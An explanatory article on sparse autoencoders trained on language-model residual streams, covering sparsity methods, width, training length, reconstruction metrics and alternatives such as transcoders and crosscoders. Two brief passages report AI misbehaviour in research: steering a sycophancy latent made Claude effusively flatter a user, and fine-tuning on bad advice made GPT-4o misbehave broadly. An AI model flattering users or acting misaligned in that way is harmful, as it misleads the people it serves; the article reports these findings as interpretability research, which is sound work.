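# Sparse autoencoders on the residual stream: what they reconstruct, how wide to make them and how long to train them

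## What a sparse autoencoder does with a residual-stream vector

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites an activation vector, a list of numbers a language model computes between its input and its output, as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what trained networks compute internally, train SAEs because people can rarely interpret the individual numbers in an activation vector but can interpret many of the learned directions. For example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reports a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

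Most SAEs work on the residual stream, the vector that runs through all the model's layers. Anyone training an SAE must choose how many directions it will learn and how many activations to train it on, and both choices draw on the same compute budget.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of d numbers for each token position. GPT-2 Small has d = 768 and Llama-3.1-8B has d = 4,096. The vector starts out as an embedding that depends on the token alone. It then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on one position at a time. Neither layer replaces the vector. Each one multiplies the current vector by a matrix to get its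 input, computes something from that, and adds the result back. Leaving out a rescaling step at each layer's input, a block does this:

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attention}(x, \text{earlier positions}), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(x)$$

After the last block, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token. At any depth, the vector equals the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. A contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative.

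The individual coordinates of a residual-stream vector have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that the model's outputs stay the same if the residual stream is rotated, so that each coordinate becomes a mixture of the old ones, and every matrix that touches it is adjusted to match. So there is no particular reason to expect any one coordinate to stand for anything. The neurons inside an MLP layer differ because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, but they are often hard to interpret too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

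### Directions and superposition

Most SAE research starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a feature (some property of the text, such as its being in French) as a direction in activation space, and the feature's strength as the distance along that direction. When several features are present, the vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by its strength. This hypothesis could be false. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a suite of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, cites published counterexamples but keeps the hypothesis as a working framework.

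A space of d dimensions can hold at most d directions at right angles to one another. Superposition means storing more than d features in that space by using directions that overlap slightly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a toy network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look faintly active too. Interference stays low as long as few features are active at once.

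Because each feature is rarely active, someone studying the model also has a chance of recovering the features. An activation of 4,096 numbers does not determine the strengths of 32,768 features, since infinitely many combinations add up to the same vector. If only a few strengths can be nonzero, the problem becomes solvable in principle, though solving it exactly takes a lot of computation. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE as an approximation that takes little enough computation to handle billions of activations. They also chose it because a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself has no means of using.

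### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has one hidden layer of n units, which the literature calls latents. Each latent has an encoder direction, which detects something in the activation, and a decoder direction, which the latent contributes to the reconstruction. In the form that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give for the general case, the two steps are

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

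Here x is the activation, z the vector of n latent activations and x̂ the reconstruction. The rows of W_enc are the encoder directions, the columns of W_dec are the decoder directions, and the two b's are learned offsets. The function σ sets most of z to zero. Training adjusts all the weights to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

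The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises activations that use too many latents, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to error. The third is optional and mainly keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive. The loss doesn't measure what the language model goes on to do with x or what the latents mean. A latent is a hidden unit of the SAE, and someone has to check separately, afterwards, whether it matches a feature of the model.

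### Four ways to enforce sparsity

An SAE's L0 is the average number of nonzero entries in z per token. The main SAE designs differ in how they keep L0 low.

The oldest of them combines a ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero, with an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the latent activations to the loss. Unlike a count of active latents, the L1 penalty provides a gradient to train on, but it also grows with the strength of each activation. Take one latent with a decoder direction of length 1, and an activation that lies exactly along that direction at distance a. The loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so the latent is λ/2 too weak even in this ideal case. Halving every latent activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction would also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. Bricken and colleagues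 prevent this by holding the decoder directions at length 1, and Templeton and colleagues by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

TopK has no penalty. It keeps the k largest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero, so L0 equals k. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU with L1 at equal sparsity, and that the gap grew with the size of the SAE. On Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues cut L0 from about 150 to 50 by switching to TopK, while explained variance stayed the same or improved.

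TopK gives a token carrying almost no information as many latents as a complicated one. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced BatchTopK, which pools the scores from a batch of B activations and keeps the B × k largest. The average stays at k latents per token, but single tokens in their trained SAE used anything from one latent to more than 80. Since a rule that depends on the rest of the batch is awkward after training, they then replace it with a fixed threshold, calculated by taking the smallest score kept in each of a number of batches and averaging them.

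JumpReLU has a separate learned threshold for each latent from the start. A score below the threshold becomes zero, and a score above it passes through unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) pairs JumpReLU with a penalty on L0 itself. For almost any given activation, a small change in a threshold doesn't affect the loss, so the gradient is zero. The loss averaged over all the data does change, because a few scores are right at the threshold. *Jumping Ahead* estimates the slope of this average loss from the scores in a narrow window around the threshold. Training pushes each threshold towards the point where dropping a borderline latent would increase the reconstruction loss as much as it reduces the penalty. Reaching a chosen L0 used to require training several SAEs with different values of λ, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso now adjust λ automatically during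 training.

The newer designs work in much the same way once trained. BatchTopK switches to a threshold rule after training, and He and colleagues convert their TopK SAEs in the same way. Neither BatchTopK nor JumpReLU is better on every measure. Bussmann and colleagues got lower reconstruction error from BatchTopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, but on the Gemma model JumpReLU harmed next-token prediction less, except at the sparsest setting. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso rate the two as nearly equivalent.

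### An example by hand

Suppose a model's residual stream has only two numbers, and the activation is x = (2, 3). The SAE has four latents, A to D, with all offsets at zero. Each latent's encoder direction is the same as its decoder direction, as it is at the start of Gao and colleagues' training runs. So a latent's score is the dot product of x with its direction. Latent C has direction (0.6, 0.8), so its score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6.

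| Latent | Direction | Score | TopK, k = 1 | JumpReLU, threshold 3.2 | ReLU, encoder offset −3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| D | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reconstruction | | | (2.16, 2.88) | (2.16, 2.88) | (0.24, 0.32) |
| Squared error | | | 0.04 | 0.04 | 10.28 |

With k = 1, only C stays active, and the reconstruction is 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.16, 2.88). It misses by 0.16 in one coordinate and 0.12 in the other, for a squared error of 0.0256 + 0.0144 = 0.04. JumpReLU gives the same answer here. A ReLU can set A, B and D to zero only with a negative offset, which also takes 3.2 off C, so the right latent fires at only 0.4, far too weakly. The threshold designs remove this flaw.

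Keeping two latents would make the reconstruction worse. B has the second-highest score, and adding 3 × (0, 1) gives (2.16, 5.88), because B and C overlap and the sum includes the shared part twice. With a plain ReLU and no offset, all four latents fire and the reconstruction is (4, 6), exactly double the activation. Training has to move the encoder directions and offsets away from the decoder's until overlapping latents stop duplicating one another, and this is a large part of what training does when the dictionary has thousands of latents.

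### Width, sparsity and training length

An SAE's width is its number of latents, n. Its expansion factor is n / d, which is 2 in the example above. It helps to know both because SAEs of the same width can have very different expansion factors. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses SAEs of the same width for GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B, but the expansion factor is more than five times larger for GPT-2. The table lists the SAEs that paper uses for three models, along with the wider Llama SAE from He and colleagues, and gives the total number of encoder and decoder weights, 2 × n × d.

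| Model | d | Width n | Expansion factor | Encoder and decoder weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 32,768 | 43 | 50 million |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 16,384 | 7 | 75 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 32,768 | 8 | 268 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 131,072 | 32 | 1.07 billion |

That is for one of the Llama model's 32 layers. He and colleagues trained an SAE of each width at every layer. They set k to 50 for both widths, so about 0.15% of the latents in the narrower SAE are active on a given token. In the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the average number of active latents per token (L0) ranges from 59 to 141, depending on the layer.

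Templeton and colleagues trained three far larger SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. Public suites from the last year or so have stayed smaller or expanded to cover more models. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with widths of 16k and 262k, across Gemma 3 models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, including mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of their network on each token.

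Training length is the other big choice. Each token position yields one activation at a given layer, so researchers measure training length in tokens. An SAE's token budget is the total number of activations it sees in training, including repeats. Bussmann and colleagues used a billion tokens, or about 244,000 steps of 4,096 activations each. Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 on 40 billion. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) tested budgets from 500 million down to 5 million, the smallest being one eight-thousandth of the GPT-4 run. Training compute scales with width times number of steps, so with fixed compute, an SAE with twice the latents gets half as many steps.

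Explained variance (EV) is the usual summary of how good the reconstruction is. It compares the squared error with the spread of the activations around their mean x̄, both averaged over many tokens:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 is perfect, and an SAE that always output the mean would score 0. Some papers instead report the fraction on the right as normalised error. Others leave out the mean. He and colleagues, for example, divide by the squared length of x, which generally gives a higher value. If the mean activation in the two-number example were (2, 2), dividing the error of 0.04 by the squared distance from the mean, which is 1, would give an EV of 96%. Dividing it by the squared length, which is 13, would give 99.7%. Published EV figures are comparable only if they use the same formula. The Claude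 3 Sonnet SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active per token on average. EV also doesn't measure how the model behaves when the reconstruction replaces the activation, so researchers use measures such as loss recovered for that.

### Why a small error is not enough

A method can easily achieve a small reconstruction error if it gives up sparsity. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method that finds d perpendicular directions, reconstructs every activation perfectly if it keeps them all. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of SAE tests, includes PCA as a baseline. Its L0 is about equal to d, which means thousands of active parts, too many for the description to be informative.

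Requiring sparsity as well does not fix the problem, because increasing the width can also make the error small. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct perfectly and be completely uninteresting. Suppose, in two dimensions, that four latents are spaced evenly around a circle and the SAE keeps only the best match. An activation midway between two latents is 45 degrees from each, and the reconstruction misses half of its squared length. With 360 latents, the worst case is half a degree off, and the reconstruction misses less than 0.01%. The code is as sparse as possible, but each latent indicates only that the activation points into a certain one-degree wedge. Any cloud of points would give the same dictionary, whatever features had produced it. In 4,096 dimensions, this would take more latents than any computer could handle, so real SAEs are nowhere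 near the limit. Still, extra width always gives training some room to lower the error by dividing space more finely, without finding anything the model uses.

In ordinary SAEs too, lower reconstruction error does not always mean better feature recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions, so they could check the latents against the true directions. Matryoshka SAEs, whose loss also trains the first few latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, matched those directions best but had poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs pick latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They lowered their error by exploiting the interference between overlapping directions and did not learn the true ones. The artificial data obey the linear representation hypothesis by construction, which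 real activations may not, so this test is if anything easier than one on real activations.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) defines an SAE's quality as how well its latent directions line up with meaningful features, and leaves out reconstruction. The distinction between feature alignment and reconstruction matters for training length as well as width. When Ghosh and colleagues varied the number of training tokens on real models, reconstruction was often close to its final level early in training, while the share of latents that matched those of a fully trained SAE was still rising.

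## Why the residual stream is the usual target

Researchers can train an SAE on any activation vector in a transformer. Most SAEs for large models have used the residual stream. The main alternatives are the hidden neurons of an MLP layer, the output an MLP layer adds to the stream, and the output of an attention layer. Some of the usual reasons for choosing the residual stream are stronger than others, and the choice has drawbacks.

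### From one MLP layer to the residual stream

Researchers learned sparse dictionaries for the residual stream before SAEs became popular. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 paper by Yun and colleagues, who learned a sparse dictionary for several layers with an iterative algorithm instead of an autoencoder. The two papers that made SAEs popular both appeared in autumn 2023. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the 512 hidden MLP neurons of a one-layer model, while Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual streams of small Pythia models.

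The residual stream became the default as SAEs grew. Templeton and colleagues used the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues used a layer about five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. In August 2024, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote in *Gemma Scope* that SAE work on more modern models had normally focused on the residual stream at a single layer.

Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream because it is smaller than the MLP layer, so training takes less compute, and because features spread over several layers should be less of a problem there. People also often argue that the residual stream carries everything later layers receive and that other interpretability methods already use it.

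### Cost

An SAE's number of weights, and with it the computation per activation, grows with the length of the vector it reconstructs. That length is d for the residual stream, but an MLP layer typically has about 4d hidden neurons. With the same number of latents, an SAE on the neurons therefore has 4 times as many weights. With the same expansion factor it also has 4 times as many latents, which makes 16 times as many weights. For a model with d = 4,096 and 4d neurons:

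| Target | Input length | Latents | Encoder and decoder weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 4,096 | 32,768 | 268 million |
| MLP neurons, same width | 16,384 | 32,768 | 1.07 billion |
| MLP neurons, same expansion factor | 16,384 | 131,072 | 4.29 billion |

Longer activation vectors also take more storage. Lieberum and colleagues saved their activations to disk because that was much more efficient than running the language model again for every SAE. Eight billion activations from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took about 100 tebibytes. Vectors four times as long would have taken about 400 tebibytes.

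This is an argument only against using the hidden neurons. The outputs of MLP and attention layers also have d numbers, because they are added to the residual stream, so an SAE on either takes the same compute as one on the residual stream. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues make the same distinction in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, where the hidden neurons were the only site they tried that called for a larger SAE. Compute therefore explains why researchers moved away from the hidden neurons, which Bricken and colleagues had used, but not why they chose the residual stream in particular.

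### Everything that later layers receive

The residual-stream vectors after layer 20, one per token position, are enough to run the rest of the model and get exactly the same predictions, because later layers receive no information by any other route. The output of the layer-20 MLP is only one of the many terms summed in the residual stream, and it will generally lack a feature that layer 3 added.

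The guarantee applies to all positions together. A single position's vector doesn't determine what the model will predict there, because later attention layers can still bring in information from earlier positions. An SAE that reads one position at a time can therefore miss information the model is about to use, even if it reconstructs that position's vector perfectly.

The residual stream is a strong choice for anyone who can train only one SAE. It is the only single place to check whether the model represents some property of the text at a certain depth without knowing in advance which layer wrote it. Doing the same with SAEs on attention and MLP outputs would take two for every layer up to that depth, plus some way to account for the embedding.

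### Features spread over several layers

Training rewards a language model for good predictions, largely regardless of which layer computes a feature, so two neighbouring MLP layers may each compute part of a single feature. Templeton and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition. They believe many features in large models are split this way, but they do not measure it.

SAEs on layer outputs can miss a feature that is written by more than one layer. Suppose a feature has direction v and needs a strength of 3. Layer 5 writes 1.2v and layer 6 writes 1.8v. An SAE latent for v with a threshold of 2 won't fire on either output, but it will fire on the residual stream after layer 6, which contains 3v. The two layers might also write in different directions, with later layers using only the sum. SAEs on the separate outputs would then learn two fragments of the feature.

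Using the residual stream solves this problem only for layers that have already run. If layer 9 adds another 2v, an SAE after layer 6 receives only 3v of an eventual 5v. Templeton and colleagues expect features that later layers partly represent to remain impossible to interpret properly, and they call the issue "very fundamental". An SAE placed later would capture more of these features, but the model may already have finished using others and overwritten them.

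### Probes and steering

A linear probe is a direction fitted to labelled examples to detect a property. Steering means adding a vector to the model's activations to change its behavior. Both commonly use the residual stream, so an SAE trained there produces directions that researchers can compare with existing probes and steering vectors or use in their place. Raising a latent's activation by δ steers the model by adding δ times the latent's decoder direction to the residual stream vector. When Templeton and colleagues held a latent for sycophantic praise at five times its highest observed activation, Claude effusively praised a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses".

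Templeton and colleagues also compared latents with simple probes. For several concepts, they took the few prompts they had used to find the latent and subtracted the residual-stream activity on the negative examples from the activity on the positive ones. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the text that activated them most. In most cases, steering along these directions also failed to change the model's behaviour as expected, even where steering with the latent had worked. They caution that this comparison, which used probes built from a handful of examples, is not evidence against probes in general.

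Training on the residual stream is more of a convenience for detection than for steering. The decoder direction of an MLP-output latent can also steer the model, because a vector added to an MLP layer's output goes straight into the residual stream. But the encoder for that latent receives only that layer's output, whereas the encoder for a residual-stream latent receives the sum of the embedding and all layer outputs up to that point.

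### The price

A residual-stream SAE has to reconstruct the sum of everything written to the stream so far. If layer 2 writes a feature that the model won't use until layer 30, every SAE in between needs a latent for it, or its reconstruction will lack something the model needs later. The wider SAEs that He and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream have about 4.2 million latents across the 32 layers, but these could represent far fewer distinct features.

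A latent in such an SAE also shows that the model represents something at a certain depth without showing where the model computed it. Part of this can be worked out afterwards. A latent's score before the nonlinearity is a dot product with x, and x is a sum, so the score splits exactly into one part per earlier layer. Leaving out the offsets and writing w for the encoder direction, e for the embedding and a and m for the attention and MLP outputs, the score after layer L is

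$$w \cdot x_L = w \cdot e + \sum_{\ell \le L} \left( w \cdot a_\ell + w \cdot m_\ell \right)$$

If most of the score comes from the layer-12 MLP, then that MLP wrote most of what the latent detects. It is harder to find out which features in the MLP's input caused that output, because the MLP is nonlinear and the equation doesn't show them. A residual-stream SAE gives researchers no direct way to trace a computation from one feature to the next through an MLP.

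### One SAE for every layer

If neighbouring layers contain mostly the same features, a single dictionary should be able to serve them all. Lawson and colleagues tested this with a multi-layer SAE. It is an ordinary TopK SAE with one hidden layer, but it is trained on the residual-stream vectors from every layer of the model, each as a separate example. Training it takes about as much computation as training one SAE per layer on the same text, but it leaves only one set of latents to interpret.

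They first compared the residual stream before and after each block using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. After they subtracted each layer's mean, adjacent layers were more similar in larger models. Even so, an SAE trained on one layer reconstructed the adjacent layers much less well. In Pythia-70m, the smallest model they used, an SAE trained at layer 2 left 10% of the variance unexplained at that layer, 43% at the layer before and 44% at the layer after. The multi-layer SAE left 12% at layer 2 and between 7% and 14% at the other layers tested, close to the results of SAEs trained on each layer separately.

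One dictionary can cover all the layers of a small model with only slightly worse reconstruction. The layers may share features, or the dictionary may just have room for separate latents for each layer. To find out, Lawson and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over the layers. They calculated the variance of the layer number, weighting each layer by how strongly the latent fires there. A latent that fires at only one layer has a variance of zero.

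Over 10 million tokens, a single latent's variance across layers averaged between 54% and 88% of the variance for all latents pooled together, depending on the model. Most latents were therefore active at several layers, which is evidence against each layer having its own set. On any one token, however, the variance was only about 1 to 10% of the same latent's variance over many tokens. A typical latent might fire at layer 4 on one token and at layer 9 on another, but it rarely stayed on from layer 4 to layer 9 on the same token.

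Lawson and colleagues had expected latents to switch on and stay on across layers, because information is supposed to persist in the residual stream. One possible explanation for the mismatch with their results is that a feature persists but its direction slowly changes, so a different latent comes to represent it. The researchers tried to correct for this with a tuned lens, a learned transformation that translates each layer's activations into something closer to the final layer's. For a single token, latents stayed on across layers only modestly more with the lens than without it. Either the correction was too crude or much of what the residual stream contains changes from layer to layer.

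These results only partly support the complaint that SAEs at neighbouring layers learn the same features. The layers share many directions, but an SAE trained at one layer is a poor substitute for one trained at the next. The detailed transfer figures come from a very small model. Multi-layer SAEs for larger models had mixed results. Replacing activations with reconstructions raised the next-token loss by 0.35 on average in Llama 3.2 3B and by 1.48 in Gemma 2 2B, even though the Gemma run used two and a half times as much training data.

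### Reconstruction at different sites

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream in several layers of Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Their design, the gated SAE, is a forerunner of JumpReLU that uses separate calculations to determine whether a latent fires and how strongly. To test an SAE, they ran the language model with the reconstruction in place of the real activation and measured the cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. Loss recovered rescales this loss so that replacing the activation with zeros scores 0% and leaving it unchanged scores 100%.

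The table shows three of their SAEs from layer 20 of Gemma-7B, all with 131,072 latents and similar sparsity. The model's normal loss is 2.543.

| Site | L0 | Loss recovered | Loss increase with the SAE | Loss increase with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 28.0 | 98.5% | 0.251 | 17.05 |
| MLP output | 24.4 | 87.8% | 0.018 | 0.146 |
| Attention output | 22.8 | 88.2% | 0.004 | 0.030 |

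The residual-stream SAE has by far the best loss recovered, but it increases the loss 14 times as much as the MLP-output SAE does, and more than deleting the MLP output would. The loss-recovered percentages are misleading because their baselines are so different. Deleting the residual stream removes everything the model has computed so far and makes its predictions worse than uniform guessing over the vocabulary, while deleting one MLP output barely affects them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues warn about this and suggest reporting the raw increase in loss when comparing sites.

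The pattern varies by layer, so a comparison of sites at one layer may not hold at another. In Gemma-7B's last layer, zeroing the MLP output raises the loss to 26.1, while zeroing the residual stream raises it to 12.5. An SAE for that MLP output recovered 99.1% of the loss, compared with 90.3% for a residual-stream SAE of similar sparsity.

Lieberum and colleagues found the same general pattern across the more than 400 SAEs of Gemma Scope. The increase in loss was consistently larger for the residual stream than for MLP or attention outputs, although the share of variance left unexplained was about the same at all three sites. Their explanation is that one layer's output is usually a small fraction of the residual stream, so a large relative error in that output changes the whole stream much less than an equally large relative error in the stream itself.

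The SAEs in these comparisons therefore replace very different amounts of computation. A residual-stream SAE after layer 20 replaces the combined output of 21 attention layers and 21 MLP layers, since Gemma's layer numbers start at zero. If SAEs on all 42 outputs caused the same increases as the two in the table, and those increases added up, the total would be about 0.45, compared with 0.25 for the residual stream. Neither assumption is safe, because layers differ and errors can compound or cancel. But the calculation shows that the lower figures for single outputs don't mean that using SAEs at those sites to describe the model's whole state would cause a smaller total increase.

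Llama Scope, by contrast, reports that residual-stream SAEs generally did better than SAEs at other sites on sparsity, explained variance and loss increase, and suggests cross-layer superposition as the reason. Part of the disagreement may come from its formula for explained variance, which doesn't subtract the mean and so favours any site where the mean is large. Lieberum and colleagues subtract the mean and find little difference between sites. The formula can't explain the disagreement over loss, however. In Llama-3.1-8B, the wider of the two residual-stream SAEs at layer 15 raised the loss by 0.162, more than removing a whole MLP output at layer 20 does in Gemma-7B. Either single layers matter much more in the Llama model or Llama Scope's claim doesn't hold for loss at every depth. The Gemma results are the better guide for now because they have a clear mechanism and published figures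 for each site, although the two Gemma papers come from overlapping teams at Google DeepMind.

Reconstruction error also changes with token position, in a pattern that depends on which activations the SAE reconstructs. Lieberum and colleagues found that error rose over the first hundred or so tokens for attention outputs and then stayed nearly flat. For MLP outputs, it peaked at around the tenth token and then fell slightly. For the residual stream, it kept rising for longer before levelling off. An SAE trained and tested on short passages could therefore look better than it would on long ones, particularly on the residual stream.

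None of this shows that latents at one site are easier to understand. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had 12 raters judge 342 latents from the three sites, mostly without knowing where each latent came from. The ratings did not differ detectably between sites (p = 0.92), but with so few latents per site, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

### Attention outputs fill only part of the space

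Attention outputs also use less of the available space than MLP outputs or the residual stream, which both come much closer to using all of it. In *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces* (2025), Wang, Ge and colleagues found that about 60% of the available directions accounted for 99% of the variance in attention outputs. They saw this in several model families and traced it to the matrix that converts the attention heads' results into a residual-stream vector.

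The vector of 4,096 numbers that an attention-output SAE reconstructs therefore behaves more like one of about 2,500. Latents that start in random directions point partly into regions with almost no data, and many never become active. Wang and colleagues fixed most of this by starting the latents inside the subspace that the data occupy. An attention-output SAE trained in the ordinary way may thus do badly because of how it is initialized, which can make attention outputs look worse than they are in a comparison with the residual stream.

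Researchers use the term "attention output" loosely. Rajamanoharan and colleagues and Lieberum and colleagues train their attention SAEs on the heads' outputs before the output matrix, whereas He and colleagues train theirs on the attention layer's output. The attention results from Gemma and Llama therefore describe different vectors.

### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE but a different training target. It reads the input to an MLP layer, which is the residual stream after rescaling, and tries to predict the MLP's output:

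$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}(x) \rVert^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

A transcoder is a sparse imitation of an MLP layer. Each latent detects something in the residual stream and writes something back to it, so researchers can trace a computation through the layer, which they can't do with an ordinary SAE. Suppose a latent in layer 5 has decoder direction u and a latent in layer 9 has encoder direction w. Leaving out the rescaling, the first latent's direct effect on the second's score is the first latent's activation times u · w. Since u · w is the same for every text, researchers can read part of the circuit from the weights alone. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used this property in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) to study how GPT-2 Small handles tasks such as comparing years.

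Transcoders also seem to produce latents that are at least as easy to interpret as those of sparse autoencoders. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose trained both on the same models and data in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), and the transcoder latents scored higher on automated tests of how well a short description predicts when a latent fires.

A transcoder doesn't describe the whole residual stream, though. Its training doesn't reward it for detecting a feature that the MLP doesn't use, even if a later layer depends on that feature. It is also affected by cross-layer superposition, because its target is the output of a single layer. Templeton and colleagues said in 2024 that they would ideally like to use transcoders, but that cross-layer superposition made this especially difficult.

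### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

Anthropic's *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) deals with that problem by letting each latent read and write at many layers. A crosscoder has one encoder matrix and one decoder matrix per layer but a single set of latent activations:

$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\ell} W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\, x^{\ell} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{\ell} = W^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}\, z + b^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}$$

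With a crosscoder, a feature that persists from layer 2 to layer 30 needs one latent instead of 29. If the feature's direction changes between layers, the latent can have a different decoder direction at each layer. A multi-layer SAE has to use the same decoder direction for a latent at every layer, but it can activate different latents for the same token at different layers.

Lawson and colleagues considered a similar design, in which the SAE would take the concatenated vectors from all layers. They agreed that it might suit cross-layer superposition better but rejected it for their purposes. Each latent would have only one activation for the whole model, so they couldn't see at which layers it was active. They also doubted that one code should describe both an early layer, which mostly represents the current token, and a late one, which represents much more of the context. The crosscoder's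 separate decoders restore some of the information about layers. The length of a latent's decoder vector at each layer shows how much the latent contributes there, but not how that contribution varies from token to token.

Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If layers 5, 6 and 9 together build a feature, one latent at layer 5 can represent the whole process, including layer 9's part, which an SAE after layer 6 would miss. This takes a lot of weights, because each layer's latents need a decoder matrix for their own layer and every later one. A 32-layer model needs 528 decoder matrices, compared with 32 for ordinary transcoders.

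Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and Anthropic used it to draw graphs of how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from a prompt to an answer. When the transcoder replaced all the MLP layers, the most likely next token stayed the same only about half the time. For individual prompts, the researchers therefore added back the transcoder's errors and kept the original model's attention patterns. The graphs show which latents influenced one another, but they don't explain the attention patterns.

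All of these methods can use the residual stream as input. They differ from a residual-stream SAE mainly in what they predict, so using one means studying how the model computes its representations rather than what it represents.

### What laboratories use now

In recent work, researchers still commonly use a residual-stream SAE at one well-chosen layer to detect or change something in a model. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used one from the middle of GPT-4o to find latents that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice had made the model misbehave more widely. Steering with those latents could increase or reduce the misbehaviour. Researchers more often use transcoders to trace a computation, as Anthropic does in its circuit work.

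Public suites increasingly offer both SAEs and transcoders. Llama Scope (He et al., 2024) has SAEs for the residual stream, attention output and MLP output of every layer in Llama-3.1-8B, plus a transcoder for each MLP. Gemma Scope had only one set of transcoders, for the smallest Gemma 2 model. Gemma Scope 2 (2025), which covers Gemma 3, has SAEs and transcoders for every model size, and crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders for some.

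## Choosing the layer, scaling the input and measuring reconstruction

Two SAEs with the same width, sparsity and token budget can get very different reconstruction scores at different layers of one model. Part of the difference is real, because the residual stream is harder to reconstruct at some layers than at others. The rest comes from how researchers prepare the activations before training and which measure they report.

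### Which layer

Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find interesting, abstract features there. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and layer 8 of the 12 in GPT-2 Small because they wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not yet specialised for predicting the next token.

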